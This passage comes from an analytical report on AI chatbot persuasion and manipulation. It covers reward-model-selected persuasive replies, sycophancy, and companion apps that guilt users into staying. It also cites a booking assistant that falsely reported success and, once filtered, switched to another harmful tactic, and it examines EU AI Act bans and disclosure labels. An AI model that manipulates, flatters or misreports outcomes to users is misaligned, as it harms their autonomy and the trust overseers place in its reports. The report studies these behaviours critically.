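The largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots measured changes in real people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 models that had been instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation.

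For some of the models, the researchers added a reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. The chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This increased the persuasive effect of openly available models by 2.32 percentage points. The effect of a small Llama model rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models that companies had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63 points.

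These results are the clearest evidence that training on human reactions can make an AI system more persuasive to real people. The researchers intended the system to persuade, but they did not have to specify what the selected replies should have in common.

Much of the persuasion in these experiments seems to have come from information. Instructions to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. They also worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. The number of factual claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions tested.

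That is partly reassuring, because people can check a claim or argue with it, but the more persuasive systems also tended to be less accurate. When a 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting replies with the reward model reduced accuracy by about two percentage points in the openly available models. Falsehood itself did not seem to persuade people, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

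Information may also explain less of the effect of training than of persuasion in general. The reward model added an average of 1.15 claims to each conversation with an openly available model. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of different instructions, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points, so the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained from training. This estimate is rough, because a claim chosen for its effect on one person may persuade more than an average claim.

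By contrast, giving the system personal details, such as a participant's age, politics and reasons for their initial opinion, increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. This is evidence against the fear that a chatbot can find the perfect argument for each voter from a personal profile alone. It does not rule out the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found, because an average across all participants can hide a large effect on a susceptible 2%.

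A chatbot can be highly persuasive without unusual techniques. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. A system that can recall relevant facts instantly has an advantage in a written debate, whether or not it has learned to exploit reactions that people are unaware of.

### Training against flattery

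The weighting that amplifies flattery can also suppress it. In the worked example, a company could subtract 0.20 from the score of every flattering answer, which would remove flattery's advantage and keep its share at 10%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such a penalty stops training from increasing agreement with users' mistakes while changing the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. They also cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said it would adjust its training methods to steer the model away from flattery.

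Flattery is hard to recognise. Suppose an automatic detector identifies only half of the flattering answers, perhaps because the others express agreement through what they leave out. With β = 0.1, the share of flattering answers would rise from 10% to 32% with the penalty, instead of to 45% without it. But the detector would miss nearly nine in ten of them. The penalty would reduce flattery but make the rest harder to find, much as the filter did in the booking experiment.

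Developers can therefore reduce a problem they have identified if they can measure it reliably. This is harder when nobody knows which response the model is triggering, because a company cannot build a detector for a tactic it has not noticed.

### Persuasion that people fail to notice

Most of these studies measured whether a message or a model influenced people, but few tested whether people noticed the influence. They therefore provide little evidence of implicit responses.

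| Source | Whose reactions it examined | Evidence of implicit responses |
|---|---|---|
| *Same Words, Different Judgments* | 94 raters | Suggestive, because few people would give an answer's position as a reason for preferring it |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | None, because the users were language models |
| El and Zou | Simulated audiences and human readers | None, because the readers reported only their preferences |
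| OpenAI | ChatGPT users | Possible, but OpenAI's account does not measure it |
| De Freitas and colleagues | People in experimental chats | Weak, because many participants recognised the pressure |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 British adults | Untested, because the analysis concerns how far opinions changed and not whether people knew why |

Most participants in the goodbye experiment seem to have known that the chatbot was trying to keep them from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues examined 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Some people may still have stayed for reasons they did not recognise. About 43% gave polite replies, possibly out of unthinking social habit. The questionnaire relied on self-reports, so it could not detect guilt that people were unaware of.

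Flattery is a more plausible source of implicit responses, since people can enjoy a compliment without realising that it has made them trust the advice that follows. One user in the online discussions reported that ChatGPT's flattery had deeply convinced them that a project would succeed, and that they recognised the influence only afterwards. A single recollection is weak evidence, but it illustrates why a complaint may come too late to protect the person who makes it.

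Separate experiments have shown that raters have biases they may not notice, that training can amplify such biases, and that training on reactions can make an AI system more persuasive to real people, but none of these experiments connects all three findings. To test the connection, researchers would have to train a model on real people's reactions, compare its effect on new people with that of the untrained version, and then ask those people what had influenced their choices.

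## Whether a ban on techniques can cover trained models

The European Union's AI Act already bans some AI systems because of how they influence people. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has forbidden companies to sell or use an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if the system also meets several other conditions. Violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator that finds one of these techniques must still prove the other conditions, which make up most of the case.

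### What a regulator has to prove

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Somebody has put the system on the EU market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system deploys at least one of the three kinds of technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
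4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines also require a plausible causal link from the technique to the distortion and from the distortion to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts this requirement as a fifth condition.

Material distortion is a test from consumer law. According to the guidelines, it requires a substantial effect on people's ability to make an informed decision. A regulator only has to show that the technique is likely to have this effect on an average member of the group the system affects, not that it changed anyone's decision.

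A trained model's effect on the average user can hide how it treats a minority. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot misbehaved only towards a susceptible 2% of users, so its average effect would have looked harmless. The guidelines allow for this problem by letting regulators consider specific individuals when a system tailors its messages or harms a vulnerable group.

For the article to apply, people must also make a decision they would not otherwise have made. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a comment on a draft, warned that a system could change what people want long before they act on it, and proposed extending the ban to changes in preferences. The final text still refers to behaviour and decisions, although the guidelines mention effects on opinions and beliefs. A chatbot that shifts people's views on a policy, as Hackenburg and colleagues' systems did, might therefore escape the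 ban until someone votes or spends money differently.

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Under the guidelines, whether it is significant depends on its severity, how it accumulates, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it lasts. Harm to many people is more likely to count as significant, but the effect on each person must still be significant. If a chatbot reproached users for saying goodbye and so kept each of a million users chatting ten minutes longer a day, the total time lost would be enormous, but the loss to each user would probably not be significant. Gabriel and colleagues mention a 2022 proposal to add "harm to one's time" and harm to one's autonomy to the Act's recognised harms, but neither is among the guidelines' main types of harm.

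Causation may be the hardest condition to prove. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) considers a Belgian man who killed himself after talking for six weeks with a chatbot called Eliza, which had promised that they would live together "as one person, in heaven". His widow blamed the conversations. But he was already in despair, so it would be hard to attribute his death to the chatbot alone.

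Krook compares this with the death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old. Instagram and Pinterest had recommended more than 20,000 images and videos about depression and self-harm to her. A coroner found that this content had contributed to her death, although no single image could explain it. The finding supports the idea that many small influences can add up to serious harm. However, it does not bind EU regulators, and the coroner did not have to decide whether a particular technique had impaired an informed decision.

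### From "in order to" to "objective or effect"

The Commission's first draft was narrower. The blogger Boucher quotes it as covering only subliminal techniques that a system deployed "in order to materially distort" a person's behaviour, so a company could have argued that it had no such purpose. By November 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had changed the phrase to "with the objective to or the effect of". The European Parliament's version of June 2023 kept this change and added manipulative and deceptive techniques.

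Under the first draft, a company that trained a model to persuade could have cited instructions to stay truthful, like those El and Zou gave their models, as evidence of an innocent purpose. Under the final text, such instructions do not settle whether the ban applies, because the system's effect is enough to bring it under the ban, whatever the company's purpose.

Lawmakers removed the need to prove a purpose, but Parliament's version raised the amount of harm that a regulator has to prove. The earlier drafts required physical or psychological harm without saying how much. The final text also covers financial harm, but it requires any harm to be significant.

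Some critics thought the EU should not have included the ban. Center for Data Innovation's *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic* (2022) argued that subliminal stimuli can at best prompt actions people already intend, and that other EU laws already dealt with subliminal advertising and dark patterns. The first point agrees with most of the experiments. The other laws overlap with the ban only partly, because the advertising rule covers audiovisual commercial messages, the rule on dark patterns covers online platforms, and neither was written for a chatbot's private replies.

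### Manipulation that nobody intended

The final text keeps the word "purposefully", but the European Commission interprets it to include manipulation that a model learned without any human intending it. Its guidelines define purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed, or "objectively aim", to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. According to the guidelines, a system might learn such techniques from training data that contain many examples of manipulation, or through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training that manipulation can "game".

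The same applies to deception, which a system may learn because misleading people improves its performance at the task it was built for. Even the "objective" in Article 5(1)(a) can be an implicit goal of the system that nobody programmed.

An exception covers manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the company has taken appropriate measures against reasonably likely harm. A similar exception can apply to a text generator that sometimes invents facts, if its provider has warned users and added safeguards. The guidelines set no threshold for how often a system must manipulate people before the behaviour stops being incidental. One plaintive reply to a user's goodbye would presumably count as incidental, but that is much harder to argue when 59% of an app's replies to goodbyes are manipulative, as De Freitas and colleagues found for PolyBuzz.

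Under this exception, a company with no deployment test for sycophancy, like OpenAI before the GPT-4o update, would find it harder to argue that it had taken appropriate measures than one that had tested for sycophancy and acted on the results.

However, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines recommend reading the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are high. A court that followed this advice might give "purposefully" a narrower meaning than the Commission does.

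### Two companion apps

The guidelines' examples show that the technique alone does little to determine whether an app is lawful. In one, a companion app uses human-like design and responds to users' emotions, which makes them more engaged. This is lawful as long as the app does not otherwise manipulate people in a way likely to cause serious harm or an unhealthy dependency. To illustrate significant psychological harm, the guidelines describe another companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent on it, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour.

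An inspector might not be able to distinguish the two apps by their features, because they differ mainly in their effects on users. Even subliminal messages can be lawful, as in the guidelines' example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses them to help people stop smoking. American broadcasting policy, by contrast, condemned hidden messages whether or not they had any effect.

A separate rule, Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Loneliness does not count as such a situation, since anyone can experience it. Cohen (2023) criticised an early draft of the Act for overlooking systems that find and exploit weaknesses in individuals rather than groups. The final version partly addresses this criticism because, according to the guidelines, exploiting loneliness may fall under Article 5(1)(a) instead.

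Liberties, a civil society group, had asked the Commission to define thresholds for "materially" and "significant harm". The guidelines instead offer factors to weigh in each case, which gives regulators flexibility but leaves companies unsure where the limit is.

National authorities enforce the ban. They can open a case themselves or respond to a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. Since people do not notice their own implicit responses, the complaint may have to come from a relative, as it might have in the Belgian case, or from a researcher who has tested the system.

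### Two definitions of a subliminal technique

The AI Act does not define "subliminal techniques". *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) compares two possible definitions. Under the narrow definition, a technique is subliminal if it presents a stimulus in a way that keeps the person unaware of it. Under the broad definition, a technique is subliminal if the person is likely to remain unaware of at least one of three things: the attempt to influence them, how the influence works, or its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs.

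Bermúdez and colleagues prefer the broad definition for three reasons. The draft's preamble mentioned both stimuli that people cannot perceive and "other subliminal techniques" that impair their choices. Researchers also struggle to establish that a stimulus is subliminal for everyone. Above all, the narrow definition leaves out many practices that worry ethicists. Uber, for example, tried to keep drivers working by telling them how close they were to an arbitrary target, such as "$6 away from making $40". The drivers could read the message but may not have realised how it affected them.

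The Commission seems to have followed this argument. Its guidelines give a general definition that closely resembles the broad one. They also mention stimuli "too brief or subtle to be noticed", which on its own suggests a narrow reading, but the phrase only illustrates the general definition. Both of Bermúdez and colleagues' definitions cover techniques that "aim at" influencing people, whereas the guidelines cover techniques capable of influencing them, a change that is useful for trained models.

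The two definitions give different results for four messages that a chatbot might send:

| Message | Narrow definition | Broad definition | Harm that could bring it under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image flashed too briefly to see | Covered | Covered | The user gambles away their savings |
| Flattery | Not covered | Covered if users tend to miss its effect on their trust | The user trusts bad advice and loses their savings |
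| A guilt-laden goodbye | Not covered | Doubtful, because many users recognise the pressure | The user becomes dependent and their health suffers |
| A well-chosen true fact | Not covered | Covered if users do not know how the system chose it | The user refuses treatment because the chatbot left out its benefits |

Accurate information is the hardest case. Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbot sent whichever reply a reward model predicted would be most persuasive. A participant could check an accurate statistic in a reply, but could not have known how the system had selected that reply. Under the broad definition, the participant was unaware of how the influence worked. The guidelines, by contrast, treat relevant and accurate information as a mark of lawful persuasion, though they also cite a judgment holding that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a person's decision.

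The same reasoning would cover the tutoring model that learned from ratings to explain fractions clearly, because its students do not know how earlier students' ratings shaped the explanation. Bermúdez and colleagues similarly include systems that develop their messages through repeated comparison tests and personalisation, because users tend not to know how those techniques work.

They give three replies to the objection that their definition is too broad. Many AI systems, such as those that compress video, do not influence decisions. A technique must also produce its effect predictably, so occasional accidental effects do not count. And the Act still allows companies to use subliminal techniques that do not distort behaviour in harmful ways. The last reply is correct, but it relies heavily on the tests of distortion and harm, since only they can separate the tutor from the manipulative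 chatbot if the definition covers both.

The narrow definition is easier to apply but hardly covers chatbots, whose users consciously read every word. Krook suggests that talk of heaven might still influence a vulnerable user through priming, and cites the experiment in which words about old age reportedly made people walk more slowly. That experiment is weak evidence, and Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026) criticises a recent article on AI negotiators for relying on it.

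The draft Act that Bermúdez and colleagues examined covered only subliminal techniques, so a narrow reading of "subliminal" would have excluded most AI manipulation. The final Act also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, which makes the broad definition less necessary. Denemark (2025) stretches the word further in *Regulating the Unseen*, applying it to deepfakes, targeted political messages and networks of bots, all of which people can see. Used this broadly, "subliminal" means little more than "manipulative", and the law loses a category that an inspector could have checked by examining the stimulus.

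### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

The guilt-laden goodbye raises a more basic disagreement. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who write about the ethics of technology, hold that manipulation is hidden influence. The case for this view is that people who can see an influence can judge it, resist it or agree to it. Open influence may still be wrong for another reason, for example because it threatens somebody. Hiddenness would also explain why manipulation insults people even when it doesn't harm them, since they have no chance to object to an influence they can't see.

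The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden. Guilt trips are the usual example, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* uses them to warn against tying manipulation too closely to secrecy. Someone whose mother sighs that she will spend Christmas alone may recognise the guilt trip and still cancel their holiday. Likewise, many participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment recognised the pressure but still sent another message.

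A defender of the first view could reply that the user sees the guilt appeal but not the training that made it common. The user might react differently on learning that training had preserved the chatbot's sadness because it kept people typing. This reply works for some users, but it cannot explain why the goodbye would seem manipulative to an engineer who knows all about the training and feels guilty anyway.

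The guidelines are mostly consistent with Klenk's view. They describe manipulation as covert "in most cases", but the ban also covers influence that people know about and cannot control or resist. This is the better rule for chatbots. If the ban covered only hidden manipulation, a company might escape it by announcing that its companion chatbot uses guilt, even if the announcement helped nobody to leave. The drawback is that regulators must judge whether people could have resisted, which is harder to establish than whether they knew.

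### Whether a list can keep up with training

Suppose the Act listed specific tactics, such as guilt appeals at the end of a conversation. There is an argument that no such list could restrain a trained model. It has four premises:

1. A list covers only the techniques it describes.
2. Training rewards whatever produces the desired reaction, whether or not it is on the list.
3. If a rule removes one technique, training can find another that works about as well.
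4. Lawmakers cannot extend the list as fast as training finds substitutes.

If all four are true, the list changes how a model influences people but not how much.

A list covers only what it describes, but a description can be broad. "Deceptive techniques" covers new lies, so lawmakers would not have needed to foresee that Williams and colleagues' booking assistant would falsely tell users their booking had succeeded. But broad descriptions tend to be vague. The legal scholar Mark Leiser, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, argues that the Act is so uncertain that some dark patterns could escape it.

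The premise about what training rewards has the best support. Training updates depend on scores, and a technique's legal status affects those scores only if the company builds it in. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, for example, filtering out one harmful tactic led the model to use another. The experiment used simulated users, but the mechanism would be the same with real ones.

The claim that training can always find an equally good substitute for a banned technique is much weaker. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the "one more thing" hint drew 3.37 more messages than a neutral goodbye, while the "I exist solely for you" plea drew only 0.70 more. A company could replace a banned plea with the hint and lose nothing, but it would lose about four fifths of the benefit if the hint were banned and it fell back on the plea. Training might eventually find a better substitute,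 but that isn't guaranteed.

Lawmakers add bans more slowly than training can produce harmful behaviour. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, such behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The EU added two practices to Article 5 of the AI Act in 2026, both concerning sexual imagery. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council introduced the idea in March, and the ban applied from 2 December, about nine months later. Even this popular ban met some resistance. In comments to the Council, Ireland supported it, but Finland opposed adding prohibited practices because they could delay the rest of the law.

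The argument therefore holds against a ban on a few narrowly described tactics, especially if the ban leaves out the most effective ones, but it does not prove that bans are useless. *Artificial Influence* (2023) considers prohibition among several responses to persuasive AI and concludes that none is airtight. A ban that removes the most effective tactic can still help people.

### Banning a recognisable output

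A lawmaker can avoid part of the problem by banning what a system produces instead of how it works. Such a ban applies whether a company designed the system to produce the output or the system learned to produce it in training. The ban on sexual imagery takes this approach. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that it covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is the same as for manipulation.

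A regulator has to assess whether such an image is realistic, whether the person is identifiable, what the image depicts and whether the person consented. It does not have to prove that the image changed anybody's decision or caused significant harm in the particular case, so the rule is much closer to a bright-line ban than Article 5(1)(a).

The ban still requires some judgement about companies. A provider breaks the rule if its system is meant to produce such images, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the ban, gives examples of safeguards such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse and filtering its outputs. Businesses and other organisations that use a system break the rule only if their purpose is to make the prohibited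 material.

A similar rule could cover some forms of trained persuasion. A legislature might forbid companion apps from claiming that they will suffer if the user leaves, and require companies to prevent such claims where they are foreseeable and reproducible. An inspector could send each app 200 goodbyes, much as De Freitas and colleagues did, and count the replies that break the rule. Nobody would have to prove that a user felt guilty, that the company intended the guilt, or that any harm followed. The rule could also forbid a booking assistant from reporting success after its tool returns an error, and an inspector could find such cases in the company's records.

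A ban on techniques works less well when the same words can be harmless or manipulative, such as "I was waiting for you." A hint that there is one more thing to say may keep a lonely person online or introduce a useful warning. Banning all such hints would also block useful warnings, and allowing exceptions would require someone to judge each conversation.

Targeting makes harmful persuasion even harder to recognise compared with prohibited images. If a system produces a prohibited image for only one user in fifty, that user can show it to a regulator, who can recognise it. But a compliment that leads one user in fifty to trust a chatbot's dangerous advice may look exactly like the harmless ones it gives everyone else.

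## Whether disclosure protects people

A regulator that cannot tell harmful compliments from harmless ones could still require a company to warn users that its chatbot flatters them. Such a rule leaves users to protect themselves, so its value depends on what they can do with the warning.

### How a notice is supposed to work

The usual case for disclosure rests on a theory from consumer research. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, described how people learn about marketers' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to cope with persuasion. A shopper who knows that sales staff earn commission may discount their praise for the most expensive television. Disclosure rules are meant to provide such knowledge when the message does not.

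Disclosure protects people only if they notice it, understand what it implies and can correct for the influence. A viewer might overlook a small label, or take the word "sponsored" as a mark of approval. *Persuasion and attitude change* reports Campbell and Kirmani's finding that people's ability to infer a persuasive motive depends on how easily the idea comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. A notice can bring the idea to mind, but a tired or upset user may still lack the capacity to act on it.

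People cannot correct for the influence of subliminal messages. The Canadian viewers who tried to guess a hidden message in 1958 knew that one existed, but this apparently did not help them find it, and people can hardly argue with a message they cannot identify. Vicary's offer to announce hidden messages did not solve this problem or save the technique from a ban. By contrast, a viewer who has seen Britain's notice about product placement can look at the product, such as a car, and discount it.

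Verwijmeren and colleagues' experiment with warnings is some evidence that disclosure protects people, but only for cases where they connect the warning with the decision it applies to.

### Labels on advertisements in chatbots

American broadcasters have long had to disclose who pays for the material they show. Labels have since spread to native advertising, which imitates the articles or posts around it, and to paid recommendations by influencers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, cite research on sponsored Facebook posts to argue that a label changes people's reactions when it reveals an intention they had not recognised, and adds little when the intention is obvious. Labels should therefore matter most on the advertisements that are hardest to recognise, though a small label is also easy to miss there.

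OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that they were available in 89 countries by October. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan may see a labelled advertisement below an answer. The company says advertisers cannot influence the answer, and it keeps advertisements out of conversations about health or politics. In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the advertisements had no effect on users' trust and that few people dismissed them. This is weak evidence that the labels work, because people might leave an advertisement on the screen without recognising it as one.

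In June, OpenAI changed the label on ChatGPT ads from "Sponsored" to "Ad" and moved it from the top left to the right side. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026) notes that such details can greatly affect how many people click. A company that earns money from clicks and tests several labels could end up with the one people notice least, even if nobody intended this.

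The label also reveals little about how the system chose the advertisement. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation and runs the auction among advertisers. Users who want to know why they are seeing an advertisement can open a menu and select "About this ad".

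Google separates advertisements from answers less clearly. PPC Land's *Google AI Mode ads blend into answers* reports that when someone told AI Mode, Google's conversational search, that they wanted a coffee maker, a paid listing appeared among the recommended models in the same format, apart from a small "Sponsored" tag. In October 2026 Google tested a heading that combined "Sponsored" with "All products". Schwartz (2026), a journalist who covers search advertising, could not tell from screenshots whether all the products were paid for (*Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*).

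Microsoft has long included search advertisements in its Copilot chatbot, according to Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots*. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would not carry advertisements.

### What a "Sponsored" label does

Labelling sponsored products may do little to protect people when a chatbot is promoting them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, then varied how a search engine or chatbot presented them.

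| How participants encountered sponsored books | Share who chose one | Score for identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine listed them first, with no label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| A chatbot listed them first and described them neutrally, with no label | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| A chatbot promoted them, with no label | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| A chatbot promoted them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
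| A chatbot promoted them while hiding its purpose | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Anyone who noticed no bias received an identification score of zero, so some people with that score may have read the labels without thinking the chatbot was biased.

The share of participants choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. The warning and labels may still have had an effect, since the margins of error range from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about one. The comparison is also less reliable because the researchers ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants. Still, even a 12-point reduction would have left the chatbot far more persuasive than the search engine.

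The chatbot's tactics help explain why. The tactic most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book was adding caveats to the descriptions of the other books, which a label on the sponsored book does not reveal. In some labelled conversations, the chatbot presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

ChatGPT's advertisements appear below an answer that OpenAI says they do not influence, so they are more like the neutral chatbot than the one that promoted books. Newer formats are closer to the chatbot that promoted books. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) describes shopping advertisements in which the company's Gemini model explains why a product may suit the customer. OpenAI is testing Sponsored Agents, which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored chatbots that people can talk to after clicking an advertisement.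 A label on such a conversation can identify the sponsor, but the user still has to work out which statements the sponsor's interests have influenced.

*LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertisements in AI answers, notes that few studies have systematically evaluated the effects of disclosure. It adds that an advertisement at the start of an answer is easy to notice but delays the information the user wanted.

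### Duties to identify an AI

AI-specific laws have instead focused on disclosing that the user is not talking to a human. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide chatbots to ensure that users know they are interacting with an AI system. It does not prescribe how companies must present the notice.

Two American states have similar rules for companion chatbots. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires a notice when a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. During long conversations, minors must also get reminders that include a suggestion to take a break. New York's companion law requires notices and periodic reminders for users of any age.

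These notices can help someone who believes they have met a human partner online. They are less useful to the user in the goodbye case, who may know that the companion is software and still feel guilty about leaving.

### Whether an AI label reduces persuasion

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers labelled the message as written by an expert AI model, labelled it as written by a human policy expert, or left it unlabelled.

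The messages increased support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support differed by only 0.11 points between people who saw the AI label and those who saw no label, with a margin of error of about two points either way. Of the participants told that an AI wrote the message, 94.6% believed it, so they had not overlooked the label. However, the label called the AI an expert, which a legal notice would not do and which may have offset some distrust.

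Some earlier studies seem to conflict with this finding. The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI instead of a human. The two findings are compatible because people's opinion of an argument does not always match how much it changes their minds.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a plainer label in a live conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them with facts and conceal this goal. One group saw no label, while another saw a card with the European Commission's badge for AI-generated content, then a banner throughout the conversation. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. The experiment was large enough to rule out the label changing this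 result by more than 3.7 points in either direction.

The label gave participants little new information, because 98–99% of them in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The label stayed on the screen the whole time, so the periodic reminders in the state laws would probably not have made these conversations less persuasive. Reminders could still interrupt a session that has lasted for hours, but this experiment did not test that. It also did not test social media feeds, where readers may not know that an AI wrote what they are reading.

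### Notices about purpose and flattery

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same AI label, but added that the chatbot had instructions to change the participant's opinion. The label also named the position the chatbot would defend and quoted its instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. Support rose by only 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the others. These participants also reported arguing more against the chatbot in their heads, which fits the persuasion knowledge model.

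This experiment is the strongest evidence here that a notice can reduce an AI system's influence. But the chatbot still changed people's opinions, and the notice may become less effective as people get used to it. The experiment also did not measure whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. If the chatbot's evidence was sound, the notice may have led some people to discount facts they should have believed.

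A warning about flattery was less successful. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. One group saw no banner, a second saw only that the chatbot was an AI, and a third saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw the same warning and a statement that such behaviour harms relationships and well-being.

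The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made them less likely to want to use it again. But people who saw the warnings were about as sure that they had been in the right, and about as willing to repair the relationship, as people who saw no label.

The experiment cannot rule out a benefit, though any benefit would be modest. The margins of error for how right people felt they were include reductions of about 0.2 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.15 the researchers had chosen as the smallest effect of interest. However, users who trust the chatbot less may wrongly assume they are protected from it.

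The two experiments differ in how specific their notices were. The political notice named the position the chatbot would defend, so participants knew which arguments to doubt. The flattery warning said only that the chatbot might agree with people who were wrong, so participants still had to judge whether they were wrong, and flattery distorts that judgement. But a specific notice may not be enough, since the "Sponsored" labels identified the promoted books and had no clear effect. Perhaps participants saw no reason to avoid a sponsored book that looked enjoyable.

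In all these conversations, researchers had told the chatbot what to do, so a company could disclose such an instruction word for word. If a model is instead trained to persuade, there may be no instruction to disclose, or only an instruction to be truthful.

### Four things a company could disclose

| What the company discloses | Example of a notice | Whether the company can provide it | Who would benefit most |
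|---|---|---|---|
| That the user is talking to an AI | "This chatbot is not a human" | Easily | Users who would otherwise be mistaken |
| Who pays | "The manufacturer paid for this recommendation" | Easily for a separate advertisement, less easily if payment affects the whole answer | Users, and regulators who can inspect contracts |
| What the model was trained to maximise | "We trained this chatbot to prolong conversations" | Usually, although training may combine many scores | Researchers and regulators |
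| Which response a reply exploits | "This reply may keep you here by making you feel guilty" | Rarely, because nobody may know | Users, if the notice is accurate |

The EU's rules on political advertising require advertisers to identify the sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain the main factors behind the selection. These rules do not cover chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest they are a better model for persuasive AI than a label that only identifies it as AI.

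For a trained model, the equivalent would be to disclose the training signal, such as user ratings or conversation length. A company knows which signal it rewarded, even if it does not know what behaviour this produced. If training rewarded conversation length, researchers could test how the chatbot replies to goodbyes, and if it rewarded ratings, they could test for flattery. An ordinary user would learn much less, because the notice could not show which answers the training had distorted.

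Companies also have reasons to keep such notices vague. Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings made people less interested in returning to the chatbot, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice made people support stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. OpenAI says in its advertising principles, "We don't optimize for time spent", but users cannot check this. The statement also does not clearly rule out choosing between finished models by how often users return. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit. For training signals, a regulator would have to be able to compare the company's statement with its training records and its reasons for choosing one model over another.

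A notice naming the reaction that a reply exploits would be the most useful to the user, but it is also the hardest to get right. A company that generates several replies and sends the one with the highest score could disclose that it expected this reply to prolong the conversation, but it might not know why. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a notice about guilt would have named the wrong reaction. Many participants recognised the pressure without a notice, so an easy way to end the conversation might have helped them more than an explanation.

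## Dark patterns and judging a design by its effects

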